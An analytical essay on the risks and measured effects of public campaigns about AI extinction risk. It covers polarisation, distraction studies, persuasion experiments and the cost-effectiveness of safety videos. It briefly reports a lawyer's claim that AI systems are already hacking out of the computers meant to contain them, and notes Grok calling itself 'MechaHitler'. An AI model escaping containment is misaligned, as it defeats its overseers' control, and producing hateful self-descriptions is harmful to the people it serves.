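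A warning that gives a date is the easiest kind to discredit. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Because he said "could", he won't be proved wrong if everyone is still alive in 2030, but many people will remember only the date. Campaigners can protect themselves by saying that nobody knows when the danger will arrive, and that the work has to start early because it may take a long time, though this makes the warning somewhat less urgent. An advocate who expects AGI within three years should say that too, and accept the loss of credibility if it doesn't come.

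### Party politics

Climate change is the example that worries campaigners most. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post about how to talk to the public after alarming AI incidents, reproduces data from a 2013 study by the political scientist Deborah Guber on US opinion about global warming. As the evidence grew stronger and experts came to agree, about half of the public became much more sceptical that people were causing it. The post attributes this mostly to social rewards. People enjoy sharing the important beliefs of those around them, so they notice arguments that support those beliefs and avoid arguments that don't. Once a belief marks someone as a member of one party, further evidence may do little to persuade members of the other.

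If this happened to AGI risk, a campaign could persuade most of the country and still fail to secure lasting policy. Any law would last only until the next change of government, and an international agreement would be very hard to negotiate with a country that might leave it every four years. This kind of controversy can also limit how large a movement becomes.

The same post argues that campaigners can make polarisation less likely by treating their listeners with respect and not exaggerating their certainty. Someone who says humanity is 99% likely to die may have reasoned carefully from a long list of assumptions, but a busy listener won't stay to hear them and will conclude that the speaker is either mad or contemptuous of anyone who disagrees. This is good advice for a conversation, but scientists' rudeness probably wasn't what divided Americans over climate change. Fossil fuel companies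 had a lot of money at stake, and party leaders told their supporters what to think. AI companies and politicians can polarise the public in the same way, however polite the campaigners are.

AGI risk had not become a party issue in the United States by autumn 2026. Coxon's warning and MIRI's book had both drawn interest from left and right. Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence may be a first step toward making it one, since both are on the left. A partisan split is therefore a real risk, and it has a well-studied precedent, but the precedent doesn't show that campaigning caused the split or that silence would have prevented it.

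A campaign can also alienate one important group without dividing the whole country. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny drones that pick out and kill people, to build support for a ban on autonomous weapons. Some alignment researchers came to think the film was a mistake because they feared it had turned the military against them without clearly delaying either autonomous weapons or AGI. If a military project were the first to come close to AGI, its leaders might then ignore the advice of people they remembered as opponents. This is only the researchers' impression, and nobody seems to have measured what soldiers thought of the film. But the film may have offended the few viewers who mattered most, and view counts would not measure that harm.

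### Distraction from present harms

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes the editorial's view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Many researchers who work on biased software, surveillance and disinformation agreed with the editorial.

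Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that if everyone starts to discuss extinction, they will spend less time on everything else. Three of them are university researchers, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. They point out that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers can't study everything, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. They accept that talk of rogue superintelligence might draw attention to AI safety in general, but worry that such an emotive subject could backfire.

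*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this with three online experiments on 10,800 people in total. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about harms AI was already doing, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

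Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The adjusted p-value shows how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least that large, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as good evidence of an effect.

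| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
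| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven rose, although only one rise was clearly more than chance. The seventh fell by 0.42, in the second experiment. This was the largest change in the table and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and asked each participant to rate every statement, whereas the second had shown each participant one statement chosen at random from each category.

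Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The extinction headlines narrowed that gap only slightly.

The experiments are good evidence about what readers think just after seeing a few headlines. They are weaker evidence about the problem Richards and colleagues describe, because a rating scale puts no limit on concern. A participant can rate both bias and extinction ten out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with time for only one subject has to choose. Hoes was careful to tell the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. She is unlikely to have tilted the study in favour of people who fear extinction, since one of them complains in the post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that she announced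 the result by calling their fear "sci-fi doom".

There is also some evidence about institutions. An analysis posted on the effective altruism movement's forum in late 2023 looked for signs that attention or money had moved away from present harms since the spring. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the extinction camp, but the findings are easy to check:

- President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased software, called it "quite comprehensive".
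- In 2021 the Ford Foundation had given her organisation $570,000 to spend over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, which is almost four times as much per year.
- Several prominent critics of present-day AI gained followers on Twitter faster during and after the wave of extinction coverage than before it.
- Google searches for most of the critics, their organisations and the harms they study showed no clear effect from interest in extinction. Searches about copyright seemed to suffer a little, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League seemed to benefit by about the same amount.

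However, at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers said other international bodies were already handling harms such as bias.

None of this rules out distraction, because ChatGPT increased interest in every AI-related subject during the same months. Buolamwini's grant might have been larger still if nobody had mentioned extinction. The search analysis tried to allow for the general boom, but it had to assume that nothing else affected both kinds of interest at once, which is very unlikely. Still, if extinction had been crowding out everything else, some of these numbers should have fallen sharply, and they didn't. Of all the ways campaigns might do harm, distraction has been tested most thoroughly, and the case for it looks weakest.

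Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't picture how the danger would affect their own lives. They argue that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern about AI. If they are right, a campaign about extinction may miss the chance to work with the campaign against present harms, even if it does that campaign no damage.

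### Free advertising

Serazio, who studies media and culture at Boston College, thinks warnings of extinction help AI companies sell AI. When he wrote in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market flotations at around a trillion dollars, and companies worth that much need to sell something astonishing. Customers who think AI could end civilisation will probably trust it with ordinary tasks such as answering their email. Coxon had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio doesn't accuse him of lying, but argues that a sincere warning can still serve as an advertisement.

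Warnings could help sell AI, but Serazio gives no evidence that anyone has bought shares or a subscription because of one. If anything, his own research suggests the opposite. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promoted efficiency and empowerment, showing AI organising book clubs and helping children write fan letters. If the threat of extinction sold chatbots, at least one company would probably have used it in a commercial. Serazio also describes AI as deeply unpopular, which would be surprising if the warnings were effective marketing.

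Investors might respond to the warnings differently from customers, since they are buying a share of future profits and may care more about how powerful AI becomes than about whether people like it. But the warnings also encourage legislators to ban the product, so a company that expected to gain from saying its work might kill people would have to be very confident that no government would believe it.

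The theory fits some speakers much better than others. When the head of an AI company says that AI is terribly dangerous and that his company should therefore build it first, listeners have good reason to notice that he profits from the conclusion. PauseAI wants the same company to stop, which seems unlikely to help it go public. Campaigners do help with AI companies' marketing when they repeat an executive's boasts about future systems as established facts. They can avoid this by relying on independent tests and saying what the systems fail at.

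### The wrong remedy

Some sceptics think the extinction message leads people to ask for the wrong things. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge of them. It rejects the idea that AI is something like a separate species that will either save humanity or destroy it.

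Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply this to campaigners. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Many AI executives believe instead that superintelligence will overcome any such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues observe that some of the industry's fiercest critics share this belief, though they disagree with the executives about whether to build the technology. These critics therefore concentrate on slowing AI down as the main way to keep people safe.

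Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. They grant that slowing down can buy valuable time. But they expect very capable AI models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when someone has a dangerous model and intends to misuse it. Better security for hospital computers would be one example. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and a public that has learned to think only about halting AI is unlikely to demand more of it.

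Richards and colleagues are more dismissive of the risk itself. They compare the argument for making extinction a global priority to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely it is that God exists. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the same reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice. They also expect plenty of warning. Before AI could do without people, somebody would have to automate mines, power stations, chip factories and the shipping between them, and governments could intervene at any stage. Rules designed for superintelligence could also hinder better ones. A limit on publishing AI models openly might help to contain a rogue system, but it would also make AI companies harder to scrutinise and their monopolies harder to break.

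The comparison with Pascal fails against anyone who thinks the risk is large. Hubinger puts the risk above 10%, and people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. The comparison works better against an advocate who says "even a tiny chance would justify this" whenever someone questions the probability.

Not everyone who dislikes the extinction message is friendly to the industry. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies over their use of copyrighted work, calls science-fiction scenarios "primarily a vessel for fear" in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) and complains that they do nothing to show which policies are realistic. He thinks a catastrophe from failed alignment is much more likely than one from a malicious machine. He also says that part of one science-fiction scenario, in which AI systems hack their way out of the computers meant to contain them,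 is already happening.

Whether campaigns point people at the wrong remedy depends on how powerful AI will become. If a superintelligence could get round any defence, securing hospitals would not protect them, and a campaign for resilience would waste the time that remains. If progress runs into the obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues describe, a halt would delay useful technology and leave society just as fragile when it ended. Someone unsure which is true has a reason to support both remedies, which don't conflict much in practice. Independent testing, strong computer security and a duty to report accidents would help in either case. People who campaign only for a ban are betting on the first possibility, and they should explain why to their supporters.

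### What cannot be taken back

All these possible harms are hard to undo, because an advocate can put off a warning until next year but can't make people forget one already given. Some researchers have therefore concluded that anyone in doubt should keep quiet. They add that public debate could worsen AGI risk much more easily than most other problems. Common sense mostly favors caution about research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, so more attention to it probably helps. Attention to AGI might lead to a treaty or to a race. Rapid growth could also harm the safety field itself. If the field became a hundred times larger overnight, most of its members would be newcomers who had not yet learned which problems were hard.

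An example with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose a campaign has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. If it starts now, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Now suppose its founders could wait until they knew which it would do, and go ahead only if it would do good. If waiting didn't reduce the benefit, the expected value would be 0.6 × 10 = 6. Even if waiting lost half of the benefit, the expected value would be 3, so waiting would still be better. Starting now is better only if waiting would lose more than two-thirds of the benefit.

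But that assumes the founders learn something while they wait. If they learn nothing, a delay that halves both the good and the harm also halves the campaign's expected value, from 2 to 1. They can't easily learn how people will react to a message without showing it to some of them. Campaigners can show draft messages to a few hundred people, or start in a single city, and find out whether listeners form false beliefs or a new dislike of one political party. But they can't find out this way whether a foreign government will start an AGI programme. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for the harms that a small trial would reveal, but much less so for the harms critics fear most.

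Silence also has effects that are hard to reverse, because people's first impression of an issue tends to shape what they think about it later. The public will first hear about the alignment problem from film studios and company spokesmen if people who understand it don't introduce it.

The argument for silence was also much stronger before 2023. Most Americans have now heard that AI might destroy humanity, and advocates cannot undo that by staying quiet. Caution still makes sense before telling the public things it has not yet heard, such as a prediction with a specific date or the details of what an unreleased system can do, and before tying a campaign to a political party. But delaying the basic warning would now achieve little, and if Coxon is right about the end of the decade, a campaign that needs five years to change a law is already late.

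## What campaigns change in people's beliefs, and what it costs

Campaigners usually report how many people watched a video or read an article. Few have tried to find out whether those people changed their beliefs, which is harder to measure. The Existential Risk Observatory has been trying since 2022, by repeating one survey question every year or two and testing particular articles and videos on groups of volunteers.

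### Who thinks of AI unprompted

The Observatory asks Americans to list the three events they think are most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It counts them as aware of the risk from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers, but not if they write only "technology". Nobody has suggested AI to them, so those who name it must already connect it with extinction.

The share of respondents who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. When the Observatory asked again in summer 2026, 34% named AI.

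Each survey had only about 300 respondents, so chance could shift a result by three to five percentage points either way. The rise from 12% to 15% could be chance, but the rise from 24% to 34% probably isn't, and the rise from 7% to 34% certainly isn't.

The percentages are less reliable than the trend. The Observatory finds respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and a reader of the Observatory's earlier work pointed out that 74% of Prolific's users had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Some respondents also contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously. Although the Observatory put "24% of the US public" in a title, it admits that its method is rough and that the latest percentage doesn't mean much by itself.

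Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put almost the same question to 1,452 British adults in summer 2024. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events. About 17% had picked AI a year earlier, when YouGov showed British people a list of possible causes. Perhaps people don't think of AI themselves but find it plausible once a pollster mentions it. Rethink Priorities suggests they may also worry about looking silly.

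Readers of the Observatory's results objected that someone might know all about AI risk but think three other dangers more likely. The Observatory replied that this must be very rare, because most people find extinction almost absurd and few have three other serious candidates. The British answers cast some doubt on that, because about 90% of respondents gave exactly three causes, mostly familiar ones. To list AI, they would usually have to leave out nuclear war, climate change or a pandemic. The Observatory's question therefore probably understates how many people have heard the warning, though it may be a better measure of how many take it seriously.

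The trend also doesn't show what campaigns achieved. ChatGPT had just come out when the Observatory ran its first survey, and by the next one at least 80% of respondents had heard of it. The Observatory suspects that faster AI progress and heavy news coverage of misbehaving AI systems pushed the figure up in 2026. All of that could have happened without any campaigning. To learn what a warning does by itself, researchers have to give it to people and see whether they change their minds.

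### What one article or video does

In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory ran ten surveys of fifty people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger from AI. Its *Paper Summary* reports that their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimate by about five points more than articles did.

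On the open question about causes of extinction, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it higher. This figure overstates the effect of the articles and videos, because the Observatory counted people who moved AI up the list but didn't subtract people who moved it down. Even if everyone had shuffled their answers at random, some would have counted as persuaded. The average probability doesn't have this problem, because decreases offset increases.

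Participants became more worried about extinction but no more supportive of military involvement in AI development. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that warnings will start an arms race, although the participants were recruited on Prolific, and the officials who set defence budgets may react differently.

The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the experiment for *AI X-risk in the News* in April 2023, with 350 Americans and seven news items. Yudkowsky's article in TIME raised readers' estimates of the chance of extinction by 11 points, more than any other item. Pieces from CNN and CNBC raised them by about 9 points. Another TIME article, by the Observatory's founder Otto Barten and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, raised them by only about 4.

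MIRI might take this as evidence for blunt writing, but each article had fifty readers, so the ranking could easily change in a repeat. The Observatory concludes instead that trusted outlets persuade better. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and TIME, and their items did well on the open question. Fox News was less trusted and did worse. However, a Fox video raised the estimated chance of extinction by about 8 points, as much as The Economist did.

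Both experiments lacked a control group. Participants who read about killer AI and then see the same questions again can guess what the researchers are interested in, and some will adjust their answers to match. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which had a control group, also found that reading about extinction made people more concerned about it, so at least part of the effect is probably real.

Nobody knows how much of the change in people's beliefs lasts. The Existential Risk Observatory didn't follow up with its participants, and relies on earlier research in which about half of such changes persisted. It used similar figures to judge its own work in 2021, when it placed two articles in Dutch newspapers with a combined readership of about 1.2 million. It cited research in which an opinion piece changed the minds of 15–20% of its readers, with half of the changes lasting. Applied to the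 whole readership, that would mean 90,000 to 120,000 lasting converts. This is probably too high, because most newspaper readers skip most of the paper, while volunteers in an experiment are given the article to read.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to about 180 people. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so may understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

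*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports matched answers from 89 people who completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event. The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carry on largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and the averages were calculated from the midpoints of those ranges.

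The average estimate rose about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and the other 54 stayed in the same range. Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%. That rise looks larger because the ranges in the middle of the scale are twenty points wide, so the median had to move by twenty points or not at all.

People who knew less about the subject moved more:

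| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing at all. Across the whole group, the correlation between familiarity and change was −0.38, which is moderately strong and very unlikely to be due to chance. Familiarity had no clear connection with people's estimates before the talk, but afterwards the people who knew least gave the highest estimates.

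The audience's average confidence in their answers also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5. Newcomers gained the most, at 0.8 points. After listening for an hour to a discussion of a subject they knew little about, newcomers may have been better informed or may only have felt that way. Kestin and Soares favour the first explanation, but the survey didn't test what anyone had learned.

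Respondents' agreement with the sentence from the *Statement on AI Risk* rose only from 93% to 96%, because almost everyone already agreed, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

None of the ten self-described experts became more worried, and two became less worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better placed to appreciate the objections, such as the one about language models. Another explanation is that the experts had already heard Soares's case and made up their minds. Two changed answers are too few to tell which explanation is right, and nobody verified the participants' expertise.

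The audience was very unusual, putting the risk at about 50% on average before Soares spoke. AI experts who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16% and a median of 5%. People at Harvard were told to assume that companies would go largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers, but most of the gap surely comes from who chooses to attend a talk with that title. The results also cover fewer than half of the people in the room. If the others didn't change their minds, the average rise across the room was about 3 points.

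The study had no control group, and the researchers surveyed the audience straight after the event, while Soares was still in the hall. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that respondents may have felt pressure to give the answer Soares wanted, but they don't discuss how long the changes might last. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk about his own book, so he had an interest in finding that it worked. The questions and figures are set out clearly enough for someone else to repeat the study, which would be worth doing with a different speaker and a survey a month later.

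Despite its faults, the study found an effect similar to the one in the Observatory's first experiment. An hour at Harvard and a short article or video on Prolific both raised people's estimates by 6 or 7 points, though from very different starting levels. The study also suggests that campaigners should seek out people who haven't heard the argument. Soares had little effect on people who already knew a great deal, and campaigners can easily end up talking mostly to them, since they are the ones who come to talks and subscribe to channels.

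### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, want laws against the most severe risks, but they think campaigners should mostly talk to the public about something other than extinction. They think warning about extinction is a bad way to get people to demand such laws, for three psychological reasons.

People avoid thinking about their own death, and when someone forces them to, they tend to cling to what they already believe. They underestimate exponential growth, so the idea of AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic. They remember and respond to information better when they can relate it to their own lives, which is hard with a superintelligence that takes people apart for their atoms.

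All three tendencies are well documented, but it is less clear that they make warnings about extinction fail. In 1983 the television film *The Day After* frightened Americans about nuclear war, and Trippenbach and colleagues themselves count it as a success. They say viewers could picture nuclear war because they had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of other cities. If they are right, people can face the prospect of mass death when they have something to picture, so campaigns might overcome the problem by explaining extinction better, without changing the subject.

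The more direct evidence is a test of 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four random messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas many would otherwise rate everything "very important".

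Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. This ranking is useful because most surveys about AI let people say they are worried about everything at once.

Mental health did badly too, even though Trippenbach and colleagues recommend it elsewhere in their paper. Much of the poor result came from one message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, and the theme was neutral without it. They also recommend talking about relationships, because 60% of people in their earlier five-country survey were worried about AI's effect on relationships, but this wasn't one of the six themes they tested. So the evidence supports messages about jobs and children, but there is much less evidence about the rest of the advice.

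Coming last in a forced ranking also doesn't mean that a message has no effect, since one message has to come last even if they all work. Trippenbach and colleagues measured which messages people thought would move them to act, and extinction came last. That is compatible with the Observatory's finding that people changed their minds about extinction, because changing your mind is different from expecting to act. But participants were predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly, and the jobs theme has a particular weakness here. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

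More importantly, support won with one message may not carry over to another problem. Suppose a campaign convinces a mother that chatbots could harm her son. She might support a law requiring age checks and banning romantic conversations with children. If it passed, companies could still train more powerful systems, but she would have what she asked for and no reason to keep campaigning.

Concern about jobs seems more likely to build support for policies that also reduce the risk of extinction. An AI system that could replace most office workers would be close to AGI by definition, so limiting how capable AI may become would address both unemployment and extinction. But voters who fear for their jobs might ask for retraining or a tax on automation instead, and neither would do much to prevent extinction.

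Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday worries about AI will make it a more important political issue and so create demand for broader rules. Some rules, such as independent testing of new systems, could catch both a chatbot that encourages self-harm and one that helps to build a weapon. But everyday worries create less demand for more drastic remedies, and least for an indefinite worldwide halt. Few people would think it reasonable to stop all frontier development because some chatbots give bad advice to teenagers.

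The researchers could have tested this by showing some people a message about jobs, some a message about extinction and some nothing, then asking all of them about particular laws, such as a limit on large training runs. They didn't ask about any particular law. Until someone runs that test, a campaign to prevent extinction has good reason to mention jobs and children to get people's attention, but weak grounds for leaving extinction out. A campaign that left it out would also have to explain itself if supporters later discovered its real purpose.

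### Pricing a minute of attention

Even a persuasive message may cost too much. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to work out what donors get for their money. They called their project *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, after the charity evaluator that estimates how much good global health charities do per dollar. They started with YouTube channels because view counts are public and the makers could tell them what they had spent.

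Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × message fidelity × message alignment

They divide the total by the cost in dollars. The first three terms give the number of minutes that people actually spent watching. Where a channel didn't supply its own figures, they assumed that the average viewer watched a third of the video. The other three terms are judgements:

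- **Audience quality** is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world and higher for people who are better placed to help. They expected it to fall mostly between 1 and 10, but an audience consisting only of the American president might score a billion.
- **Message fidelity** compares a minute of the video with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about a decade. If a donor would swap two minutes of the video for one minute of Miles, it scores 0.5.
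- **Message alignment** runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the donor wants to say. A donor who mainly wants viewers to change careers might give 0.5 to a video about pausing AI and −1 to one about speeding it up.

The cost includes the makers' unpaid time, valued at the salary they could have earned elsewhere, so that a channel doesn't look efficient just because its owner is living on savings. Any income from advertising and sponsors is subtracted.

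A commenter worked through the first half of the formula for *Writing Doom*, a short film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd. It had 507,000 views and lasts 27 minutes. If the average viewer watched a third of it and the film cost as much as the $20,000 prize it won, then:

507,000 × 27 × 1/3 ÷ $20,000 ≈ 228 viewer-minutes per dollar

That is nearly four hours of attention per dollar before adjusting for quality, and the adjustment can change the result greatly. With invented but unremarkable scores of 4 for audience quality, 0.4 for fidelity and 0.5 for alignment, the result falls to about 183 adjusted minutes per dollar. A donor who loved the film and scored it 12, 1 and 1 would get about 2,740 from the same views, length and cost.

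Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produce about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. A dollar spent promoting an existing YouTube video buys about 8 minutes, and paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10. A Super Bowl advertisement also buys about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 if each American viewer counts as three average people. Good channels look far better, partly because people choose to watch them. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the channels' figures include generous scores for audience quality and most of the others include none.

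The data behind the ranking were also unreliable. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos and TikTok clips about AI safety, complained that the ranking underestimated the watch time of his clips by a factor of ten. Correcting this raised his TikTok result from 18 to 160 viewer-minutes per dollar, even with the higher of two estimates of his costs. Miles calculated that the ranking underrated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. It put his costs at $1 million, whereas he had received about $300,000, and it left out the videos he made for a larger channel, Computerphile. Part of that dispute was about how to price his unpaid time, but a donor can't use a ranking that can be wrong by a factor of ten to choose between two decent channels.

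Miles had the highest score for audience quality, at 12. Abramovitch based this on asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone thought of Miles first, and a few said they worked in the field partly because of him. But Abramovitch had found most of these people at Mox, a San Francisco workspace, and at a local social event, where AI safety is a common interest. People there are more likely to have been inspired by Miles than his viewers in general, so their answers are a poor guide to what share of his viewers he inspired.

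Successful channels are also easier to find than failed ones. A donor who funds a new channel might get one as successful as Miles's, but is more likely to get one that almost nobody watches. Abramovitch acknowledged that he was measuring average cost-effectiveness, when a donor needs to know what an additional dollar would achieve.

Chen's funding platform, Manifund, pays for videos like these, and he disclosed that it was considering a fellowship for people who make them. Mox later advertised such a fellowship for twenty people as a chance for "attention arbitrage" at about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch had warned, however, that his post shouldn't cause large changes in funding.

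### Watching is not acting

A more basic complaint is that viewer-minutes have no value in themselves. One commenter compared measuring them to counting the bed nets a charity hands out rather than the malaria cases it prevents. Another wanted Abramovitch and Chen to track whether viewers understood what they watched, and whether they then donated or contacted a politician.

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) compares how many emails two YouTube videos led to. Siliconversations, a small channel, made a video urging viewers to email their representatives with ControlAI's online tool. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations, a much bigger channel, on a video that reached 1.4 million views. At the same rate, that video would have led to 35,000 emails, but people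 involved told Trazzi that it led to far fewer than the small channel's video did.

Trazzi thinks the results differed because of what the videos asked viewers to do. Siliconversations talked about emailing representatives throughout, whereas a general video about AI risk with a link underneath has little effect on most viewers. He proposed replacing viewer-minutes with views multiplied by the share of viewers who do what the video asks, while keeping the three quality scores. He had a personal interest in changing the formula because he had done badly under the old one, but the emails are strong evidence for his view.

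Abramovitch agreed that he ultimately wanted actions, such as career changes, protests and letters to the government. He defended viewing time as an imperfect stand-in for engagement, and asked when anyone had last acted because of a video of a minute or less. In his experience, people often read and listen for one to three years before changing careers. He accepted that a viewer's hundredth minute matters less than the first, but not by much. He was fairly sure he would rather have five or six million people watch an hour-long video (at least 300 million minutes in total) than 100 million watch two minutes (200 million).

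Others thought he should discount it much more. One commenter ranked the same channels by views per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with about 217, compared with 7 for Miles and 5 for Rational Animations. Which channel looks best therefore depends on how quickly a viewer's extra minutes lose their value, which nobody has measured.

Trazzi admits that his formula has a problem too. If donors pay for emails, they will get videos about sending emails. A count of clicks also misses the student who watches a Miles video at sixteen and starts alignment research at twenty-four, while the video at least gets some credit if viewer-minutes are counted. For a campaign that wants letters to legislators this year, Trazzi's measure is clearly better because it counts the letters. Someone trying to recruit researchers would learn more by asking a wider range of new researchers than those in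 one San Francisco workspace what brought them into the field.

The Observatory measures its work by how many people change their minds. Its founder replied to Abramovitch and Chen that 22% of people who saw its media items changed their minds about AI as an existential risk and stayed convinced. He estimated that this came to about 1.8 million people, and that the items received 254 minutes of attention per dollar, without adjusting for quality. Changed minds are closer to a campaign's goal than minutes of watching. However, he admitted that his audience figures, which come mostly from newspapers' circulation, may be too high. The 22% is also about half of the immediate effect in the Observatory's two experiments, neither of which checked participants' views again later.

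### What two videos bought

80,000 Hours has published unusually detailed accounts of two videos it made in 2025. One dramatises *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The other is about the time Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". 80,000 Hours (2025) gives these figures, including the cost of staff time:

| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
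| Total cost | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

By Abramovitch and Chen's measure, without adjusting for quality, the *AI 2027* video bought about 525 viewer-minutes per dollar and the MechaHitler video about 145. The same team made both in the same style for similar money, but the *AI 2027* video got more than three times as many views. The team had expected it to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views, which was too low by a factor of at least 178, so a donor shouldn't expect to predict how the next video will do. The team also launched *AI 2027* with a newsletter to 500,000 people, which a new channel couldn't have done.

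The 80,000 Hours website already had a large readership, so staff tried to compare an hour of watching video with an hour of reading the site. They noted that viewers are less likely than readers to be the people 80,000 Hours wants to reach, and are probably less attentive, but that most of them would never have found the website. They guessed that an hour of watching is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour of reading.

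The cost of the equivalent of one reading hour is therefore:

- between $0.33 and $33 for the *AI 2027* video
- between $1.17 and $117 for the MechaHitler video

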